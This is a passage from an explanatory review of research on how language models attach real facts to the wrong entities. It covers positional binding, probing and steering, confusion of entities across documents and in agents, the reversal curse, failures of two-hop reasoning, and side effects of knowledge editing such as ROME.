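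Suppose Ann is tenth in a list of 20 people, and the positional mechanism gives her food 2.0 points and the foods on either side 1.8 points each. If the lexical mechanism adds 3 points for Ann's food, that food gets about 92% of the probability shared among the three. Without those 3 points, it gets only 38% and the two neighbouring foods share the other 62%. A model that samples its answer would then usually name somebody else's food as Ann's, which is a recombined claim.

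The copying test is designed so that the mechanisms give different answers, so the 20% figure measures the influence of position, not the rate of wrong answers. A model can rely little on position and still answer correctly. The results show where in the prompt wrong answers are likely to come from when the more precise signals fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

The paper reports 95% agreement between the formula and the Gemma model. This figure measures how closely their probabilities match, not the share of answers the formula predicted. The researchers calculated it by subtracting the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities from 1. Spreading the probability evenly over all 20 groups scores 0.50, and the older theory, in which position alone picks out a single group, scores 0.44. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with a sharp position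 lowers its score from 0.95 to about 0.85. The probabilities are averages over 150 runs for each combination of positions, so single answers would be harder to predict.

Real documents have other text between the facts. When the researchers inserted filler sentences, small amounts changed the results little. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and positional information had nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

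### Reading the right pair behind a wrong answer

When a model names the wrong food, it may have lost track of the pairs, or it may still represent the right pair but not use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tried to tell these cases apart. Each prompt listed eight pairs of a noun and an action word, then 64 random tokens as a distraction, then a question about one of the nouns. They tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters and trained a probe on each to identify the right action word from the model's hidden state.

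They then looked only at the questions that the model got wrong. Picking one of the eight listed words at random would give the right answer 12.5% of the time. For the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probes were right about 32% of the time on average, 19.6 percentage points above chance (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). The best result was 65%, for OPT-1.3B, while the probes for two of the weakest models did no better than chance. So a probe could often recover the right pair from a model that had just given the wrong one, but in most cases the probe was wrong too.

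A probe might score well by detecting which words are in the prompt, without detecting how they are paired. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. The probe's answer changed to match the noun in the question in 15 of the 16 models, with an average score 37.1 points above the baseline.

They also used the probe to detect errors. Their score is the probe's confidence, made negative when the probe and the model give different answers. It improved AUROC by 0.079 over the model's own confidence. The gain over *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, was only 0.025, and the confidence interval included zero. Entropy may therefore work about as well for just flagging doubtful answers, and it needs no probe.

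### Correcting the answer by steering

Unlike entropy, a probe also suggests what the right answer might be. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the model's hidden state away from the typical state for the model's answer and towards the typical state for the probe's. The push was half as long as the hidden state. They tried this on eight models, with six pairs per prompt and 256 tokens of distracting text. Accuracy rose in every model, by 16.8 points on average, but the gains varied widely.

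| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers kept | Errors repaired when the researchers supplied the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 93% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 79% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 94% | 100% |

Pushing in a random direction repaired at most 18% of errors in any model, so the direction matters. But steering also made some correct answers wrong, because the probe was sometimes wrong when the model was right. In DeepSeek-Coder, even steering towards the true answer repaired only 18% of errors, so a better probe would hardly have helped. In a second version of the experiment, steering repaired at most 19% of errors in four small models from outside the Pythia family.

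Adding the probe's answer to the prompt, just before the question, worked better for DeepSeek-Coder, raising its accuracy on the eight-pair task from 27.9% to 68.7%. The same method lowered the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already right 94% of the time.

Neither method can help when the probe can't find the right pair. If a later instruction replaced an earlier pair, the probe did little better than its baseline on wrong answers, even when the prompt explained that later instructions take priority. Real prompts often contain corrections like this, such as a new meeting time. The task is also artificial, with one-word answers and random tokens as distraction. Both methods need access to a model's hidden states. The largest model in the first experiment got 97.9% of answers right, so current commercial models would probably make few mistakes on a list of eight.

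### How this differs from stored facts

Cheang and colleagues found that, for facts stored in the model, probes could barely distinguish associated errors from correct answers. The probes in *Legible Failures* can't have relied on stored facts, because the researchers shuffled the pairs for every prompt. Those probes also had an easier task, because they had to choose one of 25 action words, and their choice could then be compared with the model's answer. The probes on stored facts had to predict whether an open-ended answer would be correct, without access to the correct answer.

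So the contrast may come partly from the tests. For stored facts, Jiang and colleagues found that the right answer ranked first at some layer in 31% of a model's failures. This is close to the 32% for pairs in a prompt, although the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. In both settings, a model sometimes represents the right answer while giving a wrong one. With facts in the prompt, however, researchers have shown that they can sometimes read out that answer and use it to correct the model.

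Having the source in the prompt also lets a user compare the answer with it, which is impossible for a fact that exists only in the model's weights.

### Mixing across documents

People often ask a model to summarize several documents. If models have more trouble telling positions apart in a long list, we might expect them to attribute a detail in one document to another. It is unclear how often this happens, because the most closely related studies measured something else.

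In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to summarise what sets of two to ten news articles or conversations said about a given topic. They report that up to 75% of the content was hallucinated, but this includes points that were true but off topic. They also labelled by hand more than 700 points from summaries that each covered two documents. In the news summaries, 9% to 37% of errors misrepresented a detail, depending on the model, and 0% to 9% were fabrications, which contradicted the documents or had no support in them. Most of the other errors were vague, repetitive or irrelevant. The scheme has no separate category for a detail moved from one document to the other, and such an error could be labelled as either a misrepresented detail or a fabrication.

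*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested models on documents about different people or things with the same name, which makes their facts easy to mix up. In a typical question, the model must say in which state Judge Day was born, using documents about three judges called Day, who were born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. A complete answer gives each judge's full name and state. A *merged answer* gives more than one state without saying which judge each belongs to, so a reader could think they all describe one man. The best model, GPT-4, answered 58% of questions completely when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, the share was about 20 percentage points lower.

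Lee and colleagues noticed that their automatic scoring would accept an answer that swapped two judges' birthplaces, but they found no such swap in the 600 answers they read. When the models failed, they left out the details that tell people with the same name apart. The lack of swaps may be because the task was short. Questions had about three answers on average, each from a passage of about 100 words, and models retrieve pairs well from lists of that length.

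Some newer work names the error more precisely. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) checks summaries of financial texts using separate categories for facts attached to the wrong entity, merged claims and invented details. *Noēsis* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from a collection of files, and uses the term *cross-file confusion* for crediting one file's data to another. When a question names a file, the system finds that file by its exact name, and the prompt includes an instruction never to present one source's data as another's.

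### The right tool and the wrong target

Mixing up two people can do more damage when a model acts as an *agent*, using tools such as email and calendars on someone's behalf. An agent told to "email Alex about the launch" may correctly choose the email tool but write to the wrong Alex. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested this with 60 office tasks, five models and six ways of running the agent. The agents always chose the right tool, but with the four methods that required them to act, they chose the wrong person, file, event or record in 24% to 26% of runs.

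The reported percentages imply that just 13 tasks produced 65 of the 78 wrong actions made with the simplest method. Eight of those tasks depended on dates, such as choosing which of several launch events to move, and the agents failed them in every run. The other five gave too little information to identify any target, so every possible action counted as wrong. Without those five, the error rate falls from 26% to about 19%. The error rate was 20% on tasks where several people or things shared a name, and zero on tasks with similar customer accounts or several versions of a document.

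Showing the agent a list of possible targets did not reduce the errors. Two other methods eliminated them by letting the agent ask for clarification or decline to act. One, a *confidence gate*, allows an action only if the best target's score is above a threshold and far enough ahead of the second-best's. The other also requires the agent to record its evidence for choosing a target.

Both methods lowered the share of successful tasks, from 74% to 32% with the confidence gate and to 26% with the stricter method. Across 300 runs, the gate prevented 78 wrong actions but also reduced the number of correctly completed tasks by 127. It held back in 60% of runs even though the right target could be identified. Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary requests for clarification, but they looked for these only in tasks with a single plausible target. They also note that different instructions might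 have made the simpler methods safer.

The study did not examine the models' internals, so it isn't clear that blurred positions have much to do with these errors. When someone asks an agent to delete "the old launch plan" and there are several, the request is at fault because it doesn't specify which one. An agent that guesses has a different problem from a model that was told Ann loves pie and answers "jam".

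A wrong guess can also persist if the agent saves it. *Time and Space* (2026), which proposes a memory system for personal agents, gives the example of a user who calls both their mother and their mother-in-law "mom". If an agent links a payment marked "mom living expenses" to one of them too early, it may store a wrong link that looks just like a correct one. The proposed system keeps both women as candidates until it has further evidence, such as confirmation from the user.

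### The reversal curse

Binding may also fail when a model learns facts in training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. When asked for the parent's famous child, it was right only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question.

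The researchers could not see GPT-4's training text, so they also fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts, such as the name of a composer. When the training sentences put the description before the name, GPT-3 correctly answered 96.7% of questions that kept that order and about 0.1% of questions that reversed it. When the name came first, the figures were 50% and 0%, and on reversed questions GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. But when the fact is in the prompt, models such as GPT-4 can reverse it easily.

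Part of the cause is how models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal test, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved models' performance on reversed questions by training them on text in both directions, keeping names intact.

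Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer a deeper explanation, which they call a conjecture. They suggest that a model represents the same person differently as the subject of a sentence and as the answer to be predicted, and so never joins the two halves of its knowledge. They also suggest that people with similar names interfere with each other during training. If *a* and *b* are the representations of two people, one training step changes *a* by

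Δ*a* = −*η*‖*α*‖² *g*(*a*) − *η*(*α* · *β*) *g*(*b*).

Here *α* and *β* are the patterns of activity that the two names produce in an MLP layer, *g*(*a*) and *g*(*b*) are the gradients that training uses to correct each person's representation, and *η* is the step size. If the patterns don't overlap, *α* · *β* is zero and each person's representation changes separately. If both patterns have length 1 and *α* · *β* is 0.3, 30% of the correction meant for *b* also reaches *a*.

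The experiments support both ideas. Small models learned to reverse facts well when each person had a unique symbol, but scored 0% when people had two-part names that overlapped with other names. A new design that made the representations more consistent restored much of this ability. It worked less well as more people shared each part of a name, and better when a special memory layer kept the names apart. But the design requires knowing in advance where the model represents each person, which isn't practical for ordinary text.

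Interference between similar names could explain why a model mixes up the careers of two Michael Jordans. Wang and Sun did not test this, because they measured whether models could reverse a fact, not which false facts they produced. A failed reversal is usually closer to missing knowledge than to mixing up facts. If the right name is no more probable than a random one, any name the model gives is a guess, like Portland for Brenda Johnston.

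## Do failures of multi-step reasoning produce recombined claims?

Some questions need two facts in sequence. To answer "When was the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* born?", a model must work out that George Orwell wrote the book and then recall that he was born in 1903. Researchers call this a *two-hop question*. Orwell, whom the question doesn't name, is the *bridge entity* that links the two facts.

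If the model answers 1949, the year the book came out, it attaches a true date to the wrong relation, and "the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was born in 1949" is a recombined claim. The model could also answer 1950, the year Orwell died, or 1894, the year Aldous Huxley, who wrote *Brave New World*, was born.

An answer such as 1920 looks more like a guess, since it is a plausible birth year for many twentieth-century novelists. If the model lacks the fact of who wrote the book or when Orwell was born, that gap is the cause of the error, whatever year the model gives.

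A few extra questions help separate these cases. If the model can't name the author or can't give Orwell's birth year, it is missing a fact. If it still answers 1920 when the question leaves out the title, it is probably guessing a common answer. If it knows both facts and answers 1949, the publication year is the most likely source, though a guess could also land on 1949.

### The compositionality gap

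Researchers often set missing facts aside by counting only questions for which the model knows both facts. The *compositionality gap* is the share of these questions that it still gets wrong:

gap = 1 − (both facts and the two-hop question right) / (both facts right).

Suppose a model correctly answers two separate questions, who wrote a book and when that author was born, for 80 of 100 books. If it gives the right year for only 48 of those 80 when a single question asks when the book's author was born, the gap is the share it gets wrong, 1 − 48/80 = 40%.

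In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap on 18 tasks, one of which used 2,228 books and asked for each author's birth year. They compared models of different sizes on four of the tasks. The gap fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, but it did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion. The four tasks included the book task, but also arithmetic and translating a word's opposite into Spanish, so these figures don't measure factual recall alone.

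The main figures come from prompts without instructions. Each prompt listed ten titles with their authors' birth years, then gave a new title. A model could mistake the years for publication dates, which people more often pair with books. It would then answer 1949 by misreading the task rather than by failing to chain two facts. The researchers also tested prompts with instructions.

### Chaining two facts in one pass

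A model that must answer immediately has to find the bridge entity and use it within a single *forward pass*, one run through its layers. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced this process in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They dropped a prompt if the model still gave the correct answer (here, "Yoko Ono") without the song's title or without the word "performer", because it might have been guessing or taking a shortcut.

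To find out what a hidden state encoded, they copied it into another prompt that led the model to describe it in words. The results suggest this sequence:

1. In the early layers, the state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon.
2. Middle layers carry this information to the last token.
3. Later layers retrieve Lennon's spouse, and the last token's state comes to encode Yoko Ono.

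The model therefore has to recall two facts in sequence, and the second recall starts in a late layer. The remaining layers may not hold the fact about Lennon's wife, even if the model can state it when a question names Lennon.

In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 when the final answer was right and layer 12 when it was wrong. The delay was much smaller in some other models, and in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers. The method failed to find the bridge entity in a quarter to a half of the correct answers, so its timings are incomplete.

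Better evidence comes from *back-patching*. The researchers took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and ran the model from there. This lets the early layers process the bridge entity on a second pass. Back-patching could correct up to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model.

In that figure, an answer counts as correctable if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. The researchers also needed the right answer to know which pair had worked. So back-patching shows that many models could reach the right answer with the knowledge they had, but it is not yet a practical way to correct them.

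Sometimes a model seems not to use the bridge. When Khandelwal and Pavlick asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for the birth year of a film's director, they found almost no trace of the director, the bridge in this question, in its hidden states, even when the year was right. The model may have learned a direct link from film to year. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the bridge was detectable in the hidden states.

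A direct link could easily lead to recombination, because a book's title is linked to several years, probably most strongly to the publication year. But the study does not report which wrong years the models gave.

### What the wrong answers look like

Most studies of two-hop questions report how often models fail, but not what they answer instead. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It examines 200 two-hop examples and sorts the errors that LLaMA-2-7B made even though it knew both facts. The last column of this table gives the matching error for the Orwell question.

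| Question | Right answer | Model's answer | Share | Orwell equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen | Emmanuel Macron | France | 36% | George Orwell |
| Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | United States | United Kingdom or Italy | 15% | 1920 |
| Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | Washington, D.C. | Los Angeles or New York | 14% | 1950 |
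| Home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia | England | Italy | 12% | 1949 |

The Chinaglia error is the clearest case of recombination. Chinaglia was an Italian footballer, and the model gave Italy as the home of football. When the researchers asked for Chinaglia's own home country, "Italy" developed across the layers much as it had for the two-hop question. This suggests that the model skipped the sport and gave Chinaglia's own country. In another of their examples, a model gave "France" as the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin. Dupin is a fictional French detective, but his creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American.

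The errors about capitals are also recombined claims. Los Angeles is a famous city in the right country, but it isn't the capital. With these included, 26% of the errors give an answer that is true of the first entity or the bridge but belongs to a different question.

The most common error is harder to classify. "The head of state is France" contains only real things, so it meets the surface definition, but the model produced it by stopping halfway through its reasoning. Few readers would believe it, whereas a wrong year or city can easily go unnoticed.

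Some of the 15% that Li, Jiang and colleagues call *distortion* may be recombination. They chose that label because the singer in their example, Donna Summer, never clearly appeared in the model's hidden states. But the song's producers, Giorgio Moroder and Pete Bellotte, are Italian and British, so the model may have answered with their nationalities instead of guessing.

This breakdown is good evidence that failed chaining can produce recombined claims, but weak evidence of how often it does, because it covers a small sample from one small 2023 model, and the researchers illustrated each type with the internal trace of a single example. Nobody has shown that the proportions hold for current models.

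The researchers also corrected some errors by altering an attention component in the middle layers. They used the model's internal activity on the direct question, such as one about Poe's nationality, as the target for the two-hop question. The correction also worked on rewordings and on other questions with the same first step, which supports their view that the model had failed to produce or use the bridge properly.

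### Why knowing both facts is not enough

With real facts, it is difficult to tell whether a model has chained two facts or memorised the combination. Controlled studies avoid this problem by teaching models made-up facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an extreme result, in which fine-tuned models recalled the made-up facts perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them without written reasoning.

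In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) looked to the training text for the cause of failures in multi-step reasoning. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a birthday, an employer, a friend, an enemy and other attributes. The models correctly answered about 97% of questions about single facts, such as a person's birthday, but almost none about the birthday of a person's friend.

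The researchers then added text that combined two facts about only some of the people. After further training on questions about part of this group, the GPT-2 model correctly answered up to 76% of two-hop questions about the rest. For people whose facts had appeared only separately, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with all nine ways of writing the extra text. The models had learned to combine facts about particular people but had not learned a general method.

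The wording of the extra text also mattered. Accuracy rose to 54% when the added sentences left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did, but sentences that named the friend did not help on their own. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near zero throughout. The models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary long documents, which often mention related facts together, might provide some of the missing practice.

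Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on what different layers learn. They trained an eight-layer model on many single facts and some two-hop combinations, all expressed in abstract symbols. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second step in training, but failed if it had seen that fact only on its own.

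On their account, when a model learns the single fact that Orwell was born in 1903, its lower layers find the year and its upper layers only have to turn it into output. In the two-hop question, the lower layers find Orwell instead. The upper layers then receive his hidden state and have to look up his birth year, which they were not trained to do.

Two results support this account. First, a simple linear formula could predict the final hidden state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. For single facts, then, the upper layers were doing little more than converting the layer 5 state. Second, when the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on single facts in hidden-state form, the model became much better at the questions it had failed.

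Reusing the same layers also helped. A *looped transformer* feeds the output of its layers back through them for a second run, which can use the same stored facts as the first. This is similar to back-patching but built into the model. The design worked on all the types of two-hop question tested.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that looped models can still fail to combine facts. They trained models on two separate sets of facts but included two-hop sentences from only one set. On the other set, both an ordinary looped model and a standard model answered no more than 1.2% of two-hop questions correctly. The training data had only two to four two-hop sentences per single fact, and Zhang and Chen suggest that a looped model may need many more.

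They therefore designed models that turn the bridge back into the form of an input word before the second run. Two of the three versions answered almost every question when training rewarded only the final answer. But real language models learn to predict every word, and under that kind of training one of these two versions failed completely. The other's accuracy peaked at 78% on average, then declined to between 14% and 86%, depending on the run. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts, but it had trouble with the second step, using the bridge to find the answer.

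So a model can lose the ability to combine facts without forgetting them. Overshadowing, where one fact crowds out another, is a different cause, though both could lead to the same wrong sentence. But these controlled studies measure accuracy and don't show whether the wrong answers were true facts about other entities.

Interference between concepts would be closer to a mix-up. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict which combinations a model would fail on without testing those combinations. They represent each concept as one or more directions in the model's hidden states, and calculate a score from the angles between them:

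CI = maxᵢ (1/*n*) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|.

Here *n* is the number of directions, and *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are two of them. The score is 0 for two directions at right angles and 0.25 for two at 60 degrees. Failures increased with the score in an artificial command task, in multi-hop questions and in recalling facts in different languages.

The researchers suggest that a model has trouble separating concepts whose directions are close together. It might then use a fact about the wrong concept, but the score predicts only that an answer will be wrong, not what the answer will be. The evidence from real language models is also correlational, so something else about closely related concepts could make them hard to combine.

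### Current models without written reasoning

Larger models can combine some stored facts in a single pass. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately, without writing any steps. Greenblatt chose pairs of facts that rarely go together, and made sure that guessing a common answer would be right on fewer than 5% of the questions.

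| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini are higher because the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question as filler. The extra tokens presumably give the model more room to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini got 46% of two-hop questions right. Gemini doesn't let users switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated its score.

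The failures come from difficulty chaining facts stored in the weights, not from missing facts. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly but did worse than Opus 4 on the two-hop questions, so its compositionality gap was about 69% or more. When the prompt contained tables of all the necessary facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly.

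By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could follow longer chains of reasoning. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times. In one group of questions, the model had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each version identified Belgrade less directly than the one before.

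| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was small and informal, and Astra may have answered some questions without working through every step. But accuracy falls with longer chains, as one would expect if the model were chaining facts.

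Other tests found a similar jump. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, had estimated that the length of task models can do without written reasoning doubles about once a year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) ran that paper's tests on Astra, which scored 100% on a lookup task with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5.

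Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suggests that looping helps with such chains, perhaps because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. That would fit the results for small looped models, but *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* treats Astra's architecture as rumour.

These results conflict less with the small-model studies than they seem to. In the controlled studies, facts often appeared only in isolation, whereas large models are trained on many passages that combine facts about famous people, chemical elements and prizes. If a model can use a fact as a second reasoning step only after training on examples that use it that way, ordinary text may have supplied such examples for many well-known facts. Large models also have more layers, which might explain the difference. No experiment has separated these explanations in a commercial model.

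Scale alone hardly helped models combine two facts in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025). The study trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of text and tested them before any training as assistants. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that Bob and two others were each born in the same year as one of those three. The models then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The best models were right only about 50% of the time, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added.

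This test supplied the facts in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the models could chain stored facts. It is still useful for studying recombination, because a model that picks the wrong one of the three years gives Bob somebody else's birth year, which is a recombined claim. The model may just be guessing, though, since choosing one of the three years at random would produce the same errors.

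Greenblatt's questions have a similar ambiguity. A wrong answer will usually name a real element or prizewinner, but he doesn't report how often these answers come from facts about the entities in the question.

### Written reasoning as a remedy

The usual remedy is to let the model write out its steps, which researchers call *chain of thought*. A model asked when the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was born can first write "George Orwell wrote it". His name is then part of the text, so the model processes it from the first layer and only has to recall his birth year. Back-patching and looping also run the intermediate result through earlier layers, but without writing it out.

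With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions right, and its remaining errors seemed to be real mistakes rather than faults in the questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) also found a large gap in performance between answering immediately and reasoning in writing. Without written steps, success depended heavily on the type of bridge entity.

The gains are not always so large. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, the compositionality gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, but it fell only from 41% to 31% between DeepSeek's standard and reasoning models. The reasoning models were limited to 2,000 reasoning tokens, and some may have inferred the wrong task from the examples they were given.

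Models can also fail to combine facts from documents they have just read. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model two documents that together answered a question. Among the cases where its final answer was wrong, the model had answered both steps correctly when asked them separately in only 3% to 18%, depending on the languages used. Most failures therefore involved a mistake in at least one step, and getting better at combining the steps would not be enough to fix them.

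Asking the model to think step by step only partly solved the remaining cases. Giving it the right intermediate questions worked better, raising its average score for overlap with the correct wording from 7% to 40%, but someone has to know how to divide the question first. In up to a third of its correct answers, the model had failed the first step when asked about it separately, so a correct final answer doesn't prove that the model followed the expected steps.

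Some of the errors reported for longer chains are clearly recombinations. In one case from *NovelHopQA* (2025), a test on long stories, a model named Sir Galahad as the knight who secured a bridge, when it was Sir Percival, another knight in the same story.

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that models sometimes reverse family relations. In an example from *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), a model must name Dambar Shah's grandchild from the facts that Dambar was the father of Krishna Shah and Krishna was the father of Rudra. A model that reversed the first relation would claim that Krishna was his own father's father. Reversals were prominent in one set of questions but not in another, and the 2026 study concludes that both the form of the questions and the number of hops affect which errors dominate. The share of recombined claims in such a test may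 therefore depend as much on how the questions are written as on the model.

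## Does changing one fact in a model create false combinations?

Some facts that a model learns in training go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct them is expensive. Researchers have therefore developed *knowledge editing*, which changes a stored fact by directly altering the model's weights. When an edit also changes the model's answers about other facts, they call this a *ripple effect*.

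Editing a fact in a model helps researchers study recombined claims because they know exactly which fact they changed. They usually have to infer where an ordinary wrong answer came from.

### Writing a new value to a key

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a model stores facts. They corrupted the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, then restored hidden states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Apart from the states just before the answer, the most important were those at the last token of the name, where middle-layer MLPs accounted for most of the effect. They used this result to design an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

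An MLP contains two matrices of weights. The first turns a hidden state into a list of numbers called a *key*, and the second, *W*, turns the key *k* into an output called a *value*, *v*, so that *Wk* = *v*. At the end of the name "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the tower and the value carries stored information about it. ROME moves the tower to Rome in three steps:

1. Run the model on "the Eiffel Tower" after 50 different random openings, and average the keys to get *k*\*.
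2. Adjust the MLP's output until the model places the tower in Rome, with a penalty for changing how it completes "Eiffel Tower is a". The result is the new value, *v*\*.
3. Change *W* so that *k*\* produces *v*\*.

The new matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*\*), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*\*.

*C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia, and including it reduces the disturbance to other facts. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output becomes

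*Ŵk* = *Wk* + *r*(*v*\* − *Wk*\*), where *r* = *u*ᵀ*k* / (*u*ᵀ*k*\*).

If *r* is 0, the other subject is unaffected. If *r* is 0.2 for the Louvre, a fifth of the change made for the Eiffel Tower also applies to the Louvre. Questions about the tower's height or designer use almost the same key as questions about its location, so *r* is close to 1 for them. The model keeps those facts only if the new value still encodes them.

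*MEMIT*, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, extends ROME to thousands of facts and spreads the changes over several layers. If the columns of *K* and *V* are the keys and new values of all the edited facts, the change to each matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*V* − *WK*)*K*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹.

ROME enforces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT uses least squares to find the best overall fit (*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024).

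### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

After the Eiffel Tower edit, some of the model's related answers change to match. On the project's web page, Meng and colleagues show that the edited model places the tower in Rome when a prompt concerns travel from Berlin, and suggests other sights in Rome when asked what is nearby.

But the blog post *But is it really in Rome?* found that the edit works only if the prompt names the tower. When asked about a famous sight in Rome, the model mentioned the Colosseum, and when asked about Paris, it still placed the Eiffel Tower there. The edit works only in the direction from the tower to its city, much like the facts in the reversal curse.

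The edited model may still store the fact that the tower was built for the 1889 world's fair in Paris. If asked about the tower's history, it could then write that a tower in Rome was built for that fair. This hypothetical example combines the edited fact with one that the edit did not change.

It is hard to say what the model should write instead, because the edit doesn't specify whether the tower moved to Rome or always stood there. If it always stood there, the fair might have been in Rome too. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is itself a recombined claim, which the researchers inserted on purpose. Many editing tests use such false facts because a model can't have learned them already.

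False combinations are easier to see when an edit reflects a real change. In an example from *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), researchers change the US president to Donald Trump, but the model still names Jill Biden as first lady. Both have held those roles, but never at the same time.

### When a side effect is a recombined claim

The first-lady error occurs because the edit changed one fact but not another that depends on it. If the model states the edited fact and the outdated one together, it makes a recombined claim. If it names only Jill Biden, the answer is out of date, like the answer that Messi plays for Barcelona. If it replies that it doesn't know who the first lady is, it has failed to update but has made no false claim.

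An edit can also change facts that should stay the same. When Meng and colleagues used two of the older editing methods they tested to insert "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" into GPT-2 XL, the model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. This is a recombined claim by both definitions, since its parts are real and its source is almost certainly the inserted fact about Curie. After fine-tuning on the same statement, the model instead gave Millikan's field as "the physical and biological aspects of the human mind", which is also wrong but doesn't repeat the inserted fact. ROME left Millikan's field unchanged.

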